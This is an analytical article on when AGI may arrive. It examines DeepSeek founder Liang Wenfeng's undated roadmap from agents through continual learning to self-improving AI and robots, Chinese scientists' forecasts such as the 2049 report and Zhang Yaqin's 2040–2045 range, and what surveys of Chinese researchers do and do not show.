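Language models are the first step in Liang's account. Chain of thought relies on them, and agents rely on chain of thought, so Liang thinks no earlier work has been wasted. He also thinks each step has a limit. He said chain of thought took AI past the best people at competition mathematics and programming but did not produce AGI. He expects that even after agents have solved every problem they can, they will still be unable to replace an employee.

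In 2024, mathematics and code were one of Liang's three bets for reaching AGI. He says AI has since beaten the best people at both, and he is now looking elsewhere for what it still lacks.

Liang begins his explanation of what is missing with context, the background information a task requires. He said AI already surpasses people when it has complete context and instructions, but nobody can provide these in an ordinary workplace. After spending about two months getting to know a company, a new employee knows who a manager means by "ask Xiao Wang to come over". An AI has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him.

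Liang said that if AI could spend the same two months learning, it could replace everyone. He expects it would then be able to do everything people can, including research on the next model.

Liang must mean intellectual work rather than literally everything, because he places robots that do housework later in his sequence. This reading fits the usual definition of AGI. When an investor asked what he would want from AI at that stage, he said he hoped that AGI, leaving physical abilities aside, would be able to develop the next version of the model. That standard is demanding, since a system could match most people at most office work and still fall short of it.

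Multimodality was one of the three bets in 2024, but Liang now calls it a component, useful for products but not part of the main route. He also sees little connection at present between the limits of intelligence and either video generation or world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves), according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a set of quotations from the transcript.

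### Why continual learning comes first and robots last

Liang favors this order mainly because it saves work. DeepSeek wants each model to help build the next one, which he called the fastest route to AGI. He said AI is already very useful to the company's researchers, but it still works alongside them rather than by itself. Today's agents are limited because they can't learn effectively from experience, so solving that problem would speed up all later research.

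Liang puts robots last for the same reason. If DeepSeek started with embodied intelligence, its staff would have to do the hard work themselves, most of which a self-improving model could do later. Liang called his order the most relaxed one and joked that it would let his staff avoid overtime. Some Chinese scientists instead believe that AI needs a body before it can become generally intelligent.

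Liang still sees robots as the probable end point for his company. He said ordinary people need food, clothes, housing and transport more than they need a computer, so AI must eventually work in the physical world if it is to take over human labour.

In Momentum Works' translation, Liang also says that *general* intelligence would be "tiring and bitter" to build by hand but easy after continual learning. He may have been talking about *embodied* intelligence. The investor had asked whether DeepSeek would also build general intelligence later, which is a strange question to ask a company whose purpose is AGI unless it was about robots. Liang had also used almost the same words about robots earlier in the meeting. If the software or the AI that tidied the text confused the two terms, Liang was explaining only why robots come last. Either way, his other remarks place self-improving AI after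 continual learning.

Liang put robots last to save effort, so the order he chose is partly a plan for his company. He may be right about what DeepSeek should do and still be wrong about what happens elsewhere, where many companies are building robots now.

Wu's main objection is that self-improvement requires more than continual learning. Remembering experience doesn't enable a model to choose a research question worth asking. Writing code for an experiment is easier than knowing what would count as a correct result, and a model that improves one component may not be able to change a whole training system safely. Wu concludes that continual learning may be necessary for AI to do everything people can, but isn't sufficient.

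Liang partly answered Wu's objection when an investor asked whether taste and intuition would still matter. He said AI already has both, and gave the example of asking it to write an essay. That is weak evidence about research, because a reader can judge an essay in minutes, while a researcher may need months of computing time to find out whether an idea about training was any good. But Wu's objection is also weaker if models can acquire research judgement the way people do, by running many experiments and remembering which ones failed, and continual learning would let them do that.

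### A singularity without a critical point

Liang called the stage after continual learning a "singularity", but then said it wasn't really one. He uses the word because early forecasters did. He expects a long, gradual change with no sudden threshold.

An investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point. Liang agreed, but said progress would be non-linear because AI can speed up AI research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory takes ten months to build a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 10 percent. The second takes 9 months, the third 8.1 and the seventh about 5.3. By then the laboratory is working almost twice as fast, although no single model made a large difference.

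This makes dates hard to predict. At a steady ten months each, seven models would take 70 months. With the speed-up they would take about 52, so a forecast that assumed a constant pace would be a year and a half too late. A slightly different speed-up would change the result, and Liang did not say how large he expects it to be.

### What he said when investors asked for a date

An investor asked Liang when continual learning would bring a breakthrough. He replied that the whole world was working on it and that it may need many technologies to solve. Another investor asked when it could be solved. Liang said that nobody had found a method that really works, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not got any of them to work.

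Someone also asked in the meeting's chat how long AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up by then. Liang talked about Chinese models catching up with foreign ones and said that AGI would need at least continual learning. He then said he didn't believe China would still be short of chip-making capacity in five years. The five-year figure referred to chip supply, though it could be misread as a forecast for AGI.

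Liang did give dates for other things. He expected that within a year China would handle the shortage of high-quality training data fairly well and the industry would see that the software for Chinese AI chips was good enough. He could estimate these because people already know roughly how to do the work, whereas continual learning still needs an idea that nobody has had.

The transcript contains a few indirect hints about how long Liang expects to wait for AGI, but they aren't enough to infer a date. He said that the time for DeepSeek to turn fully to commercial work was "very distant", which would be strange if he expected AGI in a year or two. He also said it would be ideal to spend all the new money within six months. His reason for the hurry was financial, since chips earn back their cost in about ten months and money in the bank earns very little.

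Liang was far more certain that DeepSeek would build AGI than he was about the date. He said his team will definitely build it if they stay together, and that setbacks would only cause delays. His colleague Chen Deli, who identifies the same missing ability, was willing to give a range of years.

### No ceiling to scaling

Liang told investors that larger models work better and can do more, and that he sees no ceiling to scaling at either DeepSeek's present level or America's. In 2024, when Waves asked whether progress was slowing, he was "relatively optimistic".

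He said computing power limits DeepSeek. The company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had only just arrived. He put the largest foreign models at about 800 billion activated parameters, the ones a model uses for each piece of text it processes. Chinese models use tens of billions. Training a model that large would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting chips for research. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford that even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from the funding round.

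DeepSeek chooses the size of its models based on what it can afford to train. Liang said that people in Silicon Valley who say scaling has reached its end are describing their own position, because Chinese companies have never got that far. This is a good reason for DeepSeek to keep scaling, but it also means he has no first-hand evidence about whether scaling stops working at the largest sizes.

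When an investor suggested that scaling language models further would be enough to reach self-improving AI, Liang said only that he hadn't seen a limit. Elsewhere he said that a model must be capable of continual learning to deserve the name "next generation". Until DeepSeek has such a model, it can make its models cheaper, faster and somewhat better, but he doesn't expect a major breakthrough.

Liang said the search for a continual learning method needs few chips. He compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can try, where no one knows who will draw a prize. More computing power would quickly let DeepSeek train larger models, but it would do much less to speed up the discovery his roadmap depends on. This may best explain why he gives no date.

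### Is a roadmap without dates a forecast?

Liang called his sequence a timetable (时间表), but it has no dates after 2026. It lists chain of thought in 2025 and agents in 2026, followed by continual learning and then self-improving AI. Liang never said that each step takes a year, and his statement that nobody has a working method is a good reason not to assume that continual learning will come in 2027 and self-improving AI in 2028.

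The sequence is still a forecast, because it makes claims about order and cause that could turn out to be false. Any of these would count against it:

- Agents that cannot learn after training take over whole jobs, or develop their own successors. Continual learning would then be unnecessary.
- Models learn on the job for months as well as a new employee does, but people still have to direct AI research. Wu's objection would then be right.
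- Robots can do general housework and care for old people before AI can improve itself. A robot that follows simple instructions in a factory would not be enough.
- AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them almost overnight, so that the change isn't gradual.
- Much larger models stop improving, which would contradict his view of scaling.

The first two tests depend on what counts as continual learning. An agent can already keep notes in a file and read them before its next task, and someone might call that learning. Liang's two-month employee is a better standard because it concerns what the AI can do at the end, whatever the method.

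Wu suggests signs to look for between 2027 and 2029, dates that Liang has not endorsed. The important sign of continual learning is that an AI makes fewer and fewer similar mistakes after people correct it. For self-improvement, it is that AI can run several rounds of valid experiments without step-by-step direction and propose methods that others can reproduce. Writing a research plan or editing some training code would be much weaker evidence.

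Liang's roadmap puts developments in order without dating them, so it could be correct whether someone solves continual learning in 2027 or 2050. His 2024 answer included years but didn't explain how AGI would arrive. He neither repeats nor withdraws those years in the transcript, so 2029 and 2034 should stay on record as possibilities he raised in 2024. The 2026 entry for his AGI date should be blank.

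## When do Chinese academicians and institute heads expect AGI?

Liang gave investors an order of events but no dates. A group of scientists and industry experts had already published a roadmap with dates, "Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049", in December 2025. It predicts early AGI prototypes in 2030, AI that can partly improve itself in 2035 and superintelligence in 2049.

Individual scientists' views differ more. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, thinks AGI already exists to some extent, while Zhang Yaqin, an academician at Tsinghua University, has given dates in the 2040s. Song-Chun Zhu, the head of BIGAI, thinks most of the industry is using an approach that won't lead to AGI.

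### The roadmap to 2049

Yang Yuliang, a Chinese Academy of Sciences academician who once headed Fudan University, presented the 2049 report on 6 December 2025. The occasion was the Tengchong Scientists Forum, an annual meeting in the south-western province of Yunnan. The report covers ten areas of technology, from AI and robots to flying cars and nuclear fusion. ruima, in *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, summarises the 91-page English edition and lists these stages for AI and robots, which the contributors grade from L1 to L5:

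| Year | AI | General-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents that work in a single field (L1 to L2) | Research institutions are the main buyers; factory use is experimental |
| 2030 | Early AGI prototypes, deeply embedded in core industrial work (L3) | Robots move from narrow tasks towards large-scale use (L2 to L3) |
| 2035 | Partial self-evolution; jobs and the division of labour change greatly (L4) | About 30 percent of households start to consider buying one (L3 to L4) |
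| 2049 | ASI, with breakthroughs that would take people decades (L5) | As common as smartphones, at a few thousand yuan each (L5) |

The roadmap implies that full AGI will arrive between 2035 and 2049, so quoting it as "AGI by 2030" gives a date at least five years too early. Its contributors consider self-evolution, an AI's ability to improve itself, essential to AGI. The prototypes it forecasts for 2030 lack this ability, and the AI it forecasts for 2035 has only part of it.

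The report's format probably had a large influence on the choice of 2030, 2035 and 2049, which recur throughout it. The contributors expect 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, to bring ASI, mature household robots, widespread flying cars, practical general-purpose quantum computers and the first commercial fusion power. So many separate technologies are unlikely to mature in the same year, and the contributors may mean that each will have arrived by the end of the period they chose to study.

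### Does self-evolution need a body?

The contributors argue that self-evolution can't emerge in purely abstract or digital surroundings. They say an AI needs a body in the real world, where it can feel force and temperature, run into spatial limits, and learn by trial and error when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that picks up a wet glass, for example, finds out at once whether it gripped too hard or too softly, and it can learn things this way that nobody has written down.

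That argument is good for physical skills but much weaker for AI research. To build a better model, an AI has to write code, run experiments on computers and read the results, none of which requires a sense of touch. Liang's order is the reverse of the roadmap's, with self-improving AI first and robots last.

The contributors seem to use "self-evolution" to mean an agent that keeps adapting to its surroundings, while Liang is talking about a model that develops its successor. If so, the roadmap's 2035 date for "partial self-evolution" is not a forecast of recursive self-improvement, and AI could take over AI research much earlier without contradicting the roadmap.

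*智能世界 2035* (*Intelligent World 2035*), the technology company Huawei's outlook for the coming decade, also calls moving into the physical world the necessary route to AGI.

The contributors think the date of AGI depends on progress in robotics. They name clumsy hands, immature touch sensors and too little training data as the main obstacles for robots. They expect that in 2035 robots in use will visibly begin to supply the data that improves them, and they give the same year for partial self-evolution. Robots can't practise in the real world faster than real time, which may be why the roadmap puts ASI another fourteen years later. But Wang Xingxing of Unitree now expects a breakthrough in humanoid AI within one or two years. If he is right, the roadmap's dates for robots are too late, and by the contributors' reasoning its dates for AI could be too.

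### Is the roadmap official?

CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, wrote that "China unveiled" the report and described it as the country's first comprehensive effort of its kind. Officials also attended the forum, and *Tengchong Scientists Forum 2025 Opens in Yunnan* (China Association for Science and Technology, 2025) quotes Yunnan's Communist Party secretary and the association's executive secretary. A foreign reader could easily conclude that Beijing plans to have superintelligence by 2049.

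ruima advises reading the report as the view of one organised group, "not as an official position". The group drew on interviews and discussions with scientists from around the world, and Yang described the result as a first attempt. He presented a collective document, so 2049 shouldn't go on record as his personal forecast either.

ruima was struck by how little the contributors hesitate over ASI. They discuss privacy, dignity and inclusion, but spend little time on whether anyone should build superintelligence in the first place. Their dates therefore assume that the work continues. Someone who shared all their technical views but expected governments to intervene could reasonably give later years.

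### What Song-Chun Zhu means by AGI

Zhu's definition is the most demanding of any in this group, at least in the kind of mind it calls for. He told Yuan in January 2025 that AGI must have three characteristics:

- It can complete unlimited tasks, rather than a list that someone drew up in advance.
- It finds tasks for itself in a given scene. Zhu uses a Chinese expression for people who notice what needs doing without being told.
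- Its own values drive its decisions, rather than data.

A machine that met Zhu's standard would notice problems and decide what to do without an instruction, whereas a chatbot would wait for a question. If a child knocked over a glass of milk and started to cry, for example, the machine would decide whether to comfort the child or wipe the floor first according to what it cared about.

This is why Zhu doesn't think large language models alone lead to AGI. He calls it a misconception that AGI is just big data, big computing power and large models. He thinks intelligence comes from an agent's own system of values, which makes it explore and create, whereas a model trained on text passively fits outside data. His alternative is "small data, big tasks", in which an agent learns from relatively few examples by taking on demanding tasks.

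The second characteristic is the easiest to challenge. An agent built on a language model and given a standing instruction such as "keep this software secure" can already look for problems that nobody has pointed out. If Zhu replied that the goal still came from a person, he would need to explain what makes a value an agent's own, since children also get many of their values from other people.

Zhu has proposed a test for AGI, the Tong Test, which draws on the standards specialists use to track infant development. It assesses an AI's values as well as its abilities. If a large language model passed, his objection to pursuing AGI through such models would look much weaker.

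### Has Zhu given a date?

Zhu gave no year for AGI in his January 2025 interview or in the remarks to CGTN's Tian Wei that Geopolitechs published. It is harder to tell when he expects AGI because he calls Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that BIGAI released in 2024, "really the first AGI agent".

Tong Tong's world was at first just a table and some toys. Zhu's team then gave her a room to move around in, followed by a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine. They added parents and grandparents, and later a younger brother. After a time in a kindergarten, she moved to a simulated town, where one of her tasks was to find out who was responsible for a cat. According to a profile of Zhu from the World Robot Conference, Beijing's city government mentioned Tong Tong in its annual work report.

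Zhu seems to use "AGI" for a kind of system, one that grows up and acts on its own values, rather than for a level of ability. He thinks he has already built one, Tong Tong, so by his definition AGI arrived in 2024, with roughly the abilities of a small child. Nobody who defines AGI as matching adults would accept that. His entry for when such an agent will be as capable as an adult should be blank.

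### The AGI race as a struggle over narrative

Zhu also thinks that the AGI race is partly a contest over narrative. As Yuan reports it, he argues that an American-led account, in which AGI takes so much data, computing power and chips that other countries can't compete, helps to make itself true. Companies elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. International capital goes to the United States instead, where it pays for more research and widens the gap.

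He returned to the subject on 19 July 2026 in a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 published the next day. This time he described AGI marketing as a trio played by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. He thinks American politicians needed a new strategic goal after 2016, when "America First" displaced globalisation, and settled on AI, and AGI in particular. He argues that Washington tolerates a bubble because the data centres, power grids and engineers will still be there after it bursts. He compares this with the dot-com crash, which left America with the fibre-optic networks and skilled workers that supported its next twenty years of dominance.

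DeepSeek's release of R1 later in January, after the interview, supports Zhu because it showed that the barriers were lower than the American account had implied. In Liberation Daily's *Mu-ming Poo*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1 and far cheaper to pre-train than the leading models. However, R1 is itself a large language model, so its success also suggested that the route Zhu criticises could still produce progress.

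His other evidence is weaker. Technology shares were falling around the world when he spoke in July 2026, and he said this confirmed the doubts he had expressed about large models eighteen months earlier. But investors can pay too much for a company whose technology works. Zhang Yaqin made this distinction a few weeks earlier in an interview that 新浪网 carried. He compared AI to the internet in 1998 or 1999, when many companies were overvalued but the internet was not a bubble. He also pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues were growing at an unprecedented rate. That growth is hard to reconcile with Zhu's claim that much of AI's impact on society comes from media hype.

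Zhu also told the conference that the US government had made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models in June 2026 on national security grounds. He took this as a reason for China to build its own technology from top to bottom. The example fits poorly with his criticism of large language models, because a government is unlikely to restrict a model unless it thinks the model is very capable.

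If Zhu is right about the narrative, American companies and officials have a reason to prefer early dates. That doesn't show whether their forecasts are wrong or how many years to add to them. Zhu also has a rival approach to promote, and he openly wants China to have its own AGI narrative.

### Mu-ming Poo and Dai Qionghai: learning from the brain

Poo is an academician and the academic director of a brain science centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the same 2025 interview with Liberation Daily, he predicted that AI based on language models and AI based on the workings of the brain would converge within five years, which implies a date of 2030. He expected humanoid robots to take off over the same period.

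Poo's prediction is about how people will build AI rather than what AI will be able to do. Engineers could combine the two approaches by 2030 and get a system that uses less energy and learns from fewer examples, but still falls far short of people at most tasks. Someone could also reach AGI by improving language models without borrowing anything more from the brain. The prediction would imply a date for AGI only if Poo also believed that this combination was the last advance needed.

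His prediction would also be hard to judge, because some people would count a language model with a brain-like memory as convergence, while others would count only hardware that works like nerve cells.

Dai Qionghai, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, heads Tsinghua's School of Information Science and Technology and an institute of brain and cognitive sciences. In a foreword to Huawei's outlook, he also looks to the brain, suggesting that copying its efficiency and flexibility could be a turning point for AI. He finds it hard to see how steady growth in computing power would produce a leap in intelligence, so he suggests another turning point could be a new type of chip that is several orders of magnitude more efficient, perhaps one that computes with light or quantum effects.

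Dai then writes that the road to AGI is still long and that people haven't yet found the right one. Because this is in the foreword to a study of the next ten years, he might mean that he doesn't expect AGI by 2035. He might equally mean that much work remains, however quickly it gets done. His remark is pessimistic, but it includes no number and doesn't imply a year.

### Zhang Yaqin: fifteen to twenty years

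Zhang is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He is the only scientist discussed here who has personally estimated, in years, when AGI will arrive.

In *人工智能发展的一些观点*, an essay dated 6 June 2024, he expects AGI within 15 to 20 years, or by 2039 to 2044. He gave the same figure to the Chinese-language *Global Times* at the Boao Forum in late March 2025, which moved the implied years to 2040 to 2045. This shift is little evidence of whether he had changed his mind, since people who think in blocks of five years rarely adjust for a few months.

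Zhang defines AGI as AI that surpasses the vast majority of people at the vast majority of tasks, and by "vast majority" he means more than 95 percent. If that figure applies to both people and tasks, his standard is much harder to meet than matching the average person, one of the standards Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes.

He divides the journey into three stages, with these dates counted from March 2025:

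- Information intelligence takes about five years, until 2030. AI reaches human level at conversation and at producing pictures and video.
- Physical intelligence takes about ten years, until 2035. This is the stage of humanoid robots and other AI with a body.
- Biological intelligence takes about 15 to 20 years, until 2040 to 2045. Brain–computer interfaces connect large models to living things.

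The biological stage comes last and determines Zhang's date, but hardly anyone else requires it. His own definition doesn't mention biology, and an AI could presumably outperform 95 percent of people without being wired to a brain. Without the biological stage, his date for AGI with physical skills would be about 2035. For intellectual tasks alone, it might be not long after 2030, although conversation, pictures and video are only some of those tasks. Much of the gap between his date and earlier ones may therefore come from what he includes.

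In the 2024 essay, Zhang also thinks a new design may replace the Transformer, on which today's language models are built, by 2029. He says current methods waste energy compared with the brain, and he wants new ones that are a hundred times as efficient. He expects large models to remain the mainstream technology for ten years, so he is predicting a change in how they work.

His more recent forecasts are about robots. In Yicai's *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (4 June 2026), he expects that breakthrough in about 2031. In the 新浪网 interview later that month, he said general household robots might be more than ten years away, which would mean 2036 or later. He said robots for particular jobs will come much sooner, and that driverless cars have already overcome most of the technical difficulties.

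At Boao, by contrast, he thought robots might outnumber people within ten years because everyone would need one and could afford it. His roadmap had the physical stage finishing in 2035. A general household robot that arrives after 2036 would miss that date, so this stage seems to have slipped by at least a year.

He gave several reasons for the slow pace. Language models learned from more than twenty years of text and pictures on the internet, but nobody has a comparable collection of physical experience. Real environments also vary widely, and a robot that succeeds in a simulation may still fail in a real room. Extra computing power won't by itself make a robot's hands and joints work better. These difficulties wouldn't necessarily delay an AGI that handles only intellectual tasks.

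### Huang Tiejun: already, to a certain extent

Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman and a professor at Peking University, said in an interview that "artificial general intelligence has already been realized to a certain extent" (translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*). He gave the interview after *Nature* published a paper by his institute in February 2026. He argues that today's models are more capable than many people, so it has become somewhat unreasonable not to call them general.

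Huang adds that if AGI must be self-aware, it hasn't been achieved, or at least the question is open. He says the term had this stricter meaning when it emerged in the 1990s, but that is doubtful. Gubrud's 1997 wording compares machines with the human brain in complexity and speed, and an AI could match the brain in both without being self-aware.

Huang is confident because he thinks researchers found the route to AGI in 2018, when they trained the Transformer to predict the next token (a word or other small piece of data). His institute's paper describes Emu3, a model that applies this method to text, images and video. It performed about as well as leading models designed for each kind of task. A version for robots also matched specialised systems on a test of long sequences of movements.

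These results are good evidence that a single method can handle many kinds of data. They are much weaker evidence on whether AGI exists, because they compare Emu3 with other AI models rather than with people. A system could match the best AI at controlling a robot arm and still be less dexterous than a child.

The interviewers also raised the objection that nobody fully understands how large models work. Huang replied that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was a mature science. His answer is fair because people can test what a model does without knowing how it works, but it doesn't address Liang and Chen Deli's objection that models still lack continual learning.

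Huang says that the language and images on the internet can't support "true general intelligence", and that models will also need data from scientific experiments and the physical world. He doesn't say what year he expects models to reach that level. His "already" therefore applies only to the loosest definition of AGI.

The economist Zhu Jiaming, who chairs a committee at a digital finance institute in southern China, went further than Huang. He told a business conference in December 2026 that AI had entered "the AGI era" that year. According to *经济学家朱嘉明：2026年人工智能进入AGI时代* (张, 2026), he believes that leading models have crossed thresholds in generality, autonomy and creativity. He pointed out that the tasks they can complete alone had grown in length from a few hours to about 40 hours in little more than a year.

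Forty hours is a full working week, so this is a remarkable change. But the figure measures how long a model can keep working, which is weak evidence of how many kinds of work it can do or whether it will be better at the job the following week. Zhu Jiaming also isn't an AI researcher or the head of an AI institute, so his remark can be read alongside the scientists' forecasts but shouldn't be counted as one of them.

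### How far apart are the scientists?

| Source of the forecast | Position | Date of statement | Implied year for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI | Early 2026 | Already, on a loose definition; none on a stricter one |
| The 2049 report | A group's view, which an academician presented | December 2025 | Between 2035 and 2049 |
| Zhang Yaqin | Academician and institute head | March 2025 | 2040 to 2045 |
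| Song-Chun Zhu | Head of BIGAI | January 2025 | None |
| Dai Qionghai | Academician and institute head | About 2025 | None; the road is "still long" |
| Mu-ming Poo | Academician | 2025 | None; his 2030 is for a merging of methods |

The published accounts that give Zhu's and Huang's posts don't describe either of them as an academician.

The scientists' dates for AGI range from "already" to 2045, but they may disagree much less about what AI can do. Zhang said at Boao that AI had already approached or passed the human average in many tasks. Huang would surely agree, and he calls that level of ability a form of AGI. Zhang's definition requires a system that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything and also has a link to biology.

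The institute heads' views don't match those of the company founders or the academicians. Huang is more optimistic than any of the founders, none of whom has said that AGI is here. Zhang's range falls in the later half of Chen Deli's (2035 to 2045) and fits Robin Li's old estimate of more than ten years. Song-Chun Zhu's view is closest to Dai's, since both think the field has not yet settled on the right approach, although Zhu is much surer of what it is.

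A person's research is a better guide to their answer than their job title. BAAI trains models to predict the next token, and its chairman says this is the route to AGI. BIGAI builds agents with values, which its head says AGI must have. Poo studies the brain and expects AI to become more like it. Zhang's institute has produced companies in drug discovery, driverless cars and robotics, and his roadmap includes physical and biological intelligence. Scientists naturally choose to work on what they think matters most, so this pattern needn't reflect self-interest. But it does mean that each of them is judging how far away AGI is by the approach they know best.

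There is little evidence that academicians expect AGI later than founders do. It consists of Zhang's range, a collective report and one adjective in Dai's foreword. All three date from 2025 or earlier, before the models that changed Wang Xingxing's mind about robots. Asking many researchers the same question, as Zeng Yi did in his survey, is a better way to find out what Chinese scientists in general expect.

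## What do surveys of Chinese researchers show?

In 2021, Zeng Yi and Kang Sun asked more than a thousand people in China when AI would match or surpass humans, and the most common answer was 2050. They concluded that people in China may expect this later than foreign experts do, but they compared two different quantities.

In international surveys from 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, by contrast, researchers who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America, although the 2019 difference may be due to chance. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked researchers in China for a date.

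### Who answered the 2021 survey?

Zeng works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sun is a researcher at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng founded. They ran the survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and published the results in 2023.

Zeng and Sun posted 13 questions online for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* and shared them on the messaging app WeChat, including in groups of friends. They received 1,049 replies and discarded 17, leaving 1,032.

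| Respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| AI scholars | 14.15% |
| People in AI research and development at a technical level | 14.73% |
| People in other natural sciences | 27.33% |
| Scholars in the humanities and social sciences | 5.33% |
| People in other professions | 38.47% |

Only about 300 of the 1,032 respondents worked in AI. Anyone could pass on the survey link, so nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond, or how they differed from those who did.

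The sample also includes 63 people with academic honours, who were fellows or distinguished scholars of three Chinese professional societies for AI, computing and automation, or scholars of BAAI. Zeng and Sun invited them through the four organisations, with help from Huang Tiejun, who now chairs BAAI.

### What did they expect?

Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", a term they used for human-level AI and superintelligence together. Over 76 percent of the AI researchers and developers thought it was achievable, and the other groups gave similar answers.

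The most common answer was 2050, and the second most common was "after 2120". These answers are at least 70 years apart, so calling 2050 the consensus would be misleading. The most common answer can also be far from the median. If 30 out of 100 people chose 2050 and the other 70 chose various later dates, the median would be later than 2050.

The AI researchers and developers were more likely than humanities scholars or people in other professions to say that strong AI will never arrive. Some respondents thought that machines can't have consciousness or emotions, which they considered essential to strong AI.

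Zeng and Sun asked the honoured group a separate question about "autonomous AI", meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment. Respondents chose the most advanced animal whose level it could reach by 2030. The percentages fit 62 answers, which gives these numbers of people:

| Level by 2030 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous AI by then | 17 | 27.42% |
| Fruit fly | 13 | 20.97% |
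| Rat | 10 | 16.13% |
| Marmoset, a small monkey | 5 | 8.06% |
| Zebrafish | 5 | 8.06% |
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 5 | 8.06% |
| Human | 3 | 4.84% |
| Autonomous AI is impossible | 4 | 6.45% |

Three of the 62 respondents, or 4.84 percent, chose "human." The other 59 could each have thought human-level AI by 2030 was unlikely but possible, so the result doesn't mean that the group saw a 5 percent chance of it.

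The animal scale is also hard to apply to today's models. A language model can write software, which no rat can do, but a rat is far better at finding its way around an unfamiliar building. Someone who chose "rat" in 2021 could reasonably say in 2026 that AI had done much better than they expected, or that it still hadn't reached a rat's level.

### Do people in China expect strong AI later?

Zeng and Sun found that 89.08 percent of all respondents, and 87.88 percent of those in AI, chose some date for strong AI, counting "after 2120" as a date. They compared this with a foreign survey from early 2017, described in Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

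Walsh asked 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts by what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. Surveys define HLMI differently, and Walsh defined it as a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 90 percent chance was 2109 among the AI experts and 2118 among the robotics experts.

Zeng and Sun treated those as the years by which 90 percent of the experts expected HLMI. Because "after 2120" is later than both, they suggested that Chinese scholars may be less optimistic about the date. However, their 89 percent is a share of people, while Walsh's 90 percent is each person's level of confidence.

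If nine of ten respondents to the Chinese survey chose 2035 and one chose "never", 90 percent would have chosen "after 2120" or an earlier date. By Zeng and Sun's method, this group would seem to expect strong AI later than Walsh's experts do, although nine of its ten members expect it by 2035. The total would still be 90 percent if those nine had chosen "after 2120" instead. Because the total includes every available date, it can't distinguish a group that expects strong AI soon from one that expects it in a century.

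Suppose a foreign expert sees a 10 percent chance of strong AI by 2035, a 50 percent chance by 2060 and a 90 percent chance by 2110. If Zeng and Sun asked her when she expected it, she would probably say around 2060. But their comparison uses 2110, the year by which she would be almost sure.

### A fairer comparison

Walsh's dates for a 50 percent chance, 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the robotics experts, are a better match for the Chinese answers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated in 2024) notes that it is unclear what people mean when they give a date without a probability, but they may mean even odds. The most common Chinese answer, 2050, is 11 years earlier than the AI experts' median. That doesn't show that people in China expected strong AI sooner, because so many respondents chose "after 2120" that the Chinese median could be later than 2061.

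The 89 percent figure can also be compared more directly with a survey that Walsh describes. In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society, when they expected superintelligence. Seventy-five percent chose some date, and the rest said never. On this measure, the Chinese respondents were more confident than the fellows. But Etzioni set a higher bar, defining superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

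Zeng and Sun cite the same 75 percent when they discuss whether strong AI is possible at all. They put it beside their own figure of just over 76 percent, which makes the two groups look almost identical.

Only about three-quarters thought strong AI achievable, yet 89 percent chose a date for it. Respondents could skip questions, so some doubters may have left the question about dates blank. Others may have chosen "after 2120" as a milder way of saying "never".

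Even if Zeng and Sun's method were sound, the result would depend on which foreign survey they used. AI Impacts lists 2119 as the year for a 90 percent chance in a 2019 survey and 2288 in one from 2022. Compared with 2288, "after 2120" could easily seem early. Walsh's figures are uncertain too. The last year his experts could choose was 2100, followed by the options "after 2100" and "never", so a median of 2109 depends on which year he assigned to "after 2100".

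Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, later made the mistake worse by writing that around 90 percent of the Chinese respondents thought strong AI would appear *only* after 2120. That can't be right, since more people chose 2050 than any other date.

### What did researchers from Asia expect in the international surveys?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than Walsh did, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the 352 respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061.

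| Where respondents had studied | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| China | 28 | 2044 |
| Asia as a whole | 30 | 2046 |
| North America as a whole | 74 | 2090 |
| United States | 76 | 2092 |

The 44-year gap between Asia and North America is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues also ran a regression that held constant several other factors, including seniority, citations and the wording of the question. In that analysis, researchers who had studied in North America put HLMI nearly three times as many years away as those who had studied in Asia.

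However, the figure for China doesn't measure opinion inside the country, because Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they took their first degree. Many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere.

The groups were also small. About 30 percent of respondents had studied in Asia, and 259 people answered the HLMI question. If the share was the same among those 259, the Asian figure comes from about 80 people and the Chinese figure from fewer.

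The same researchers gave much later dates when the question was about jobs:

| Event | Asia, years from 2016 | North America, years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can drive trucks | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Machines can work in shops | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Machines can work as surgeons | 31.4 | 41.0 |
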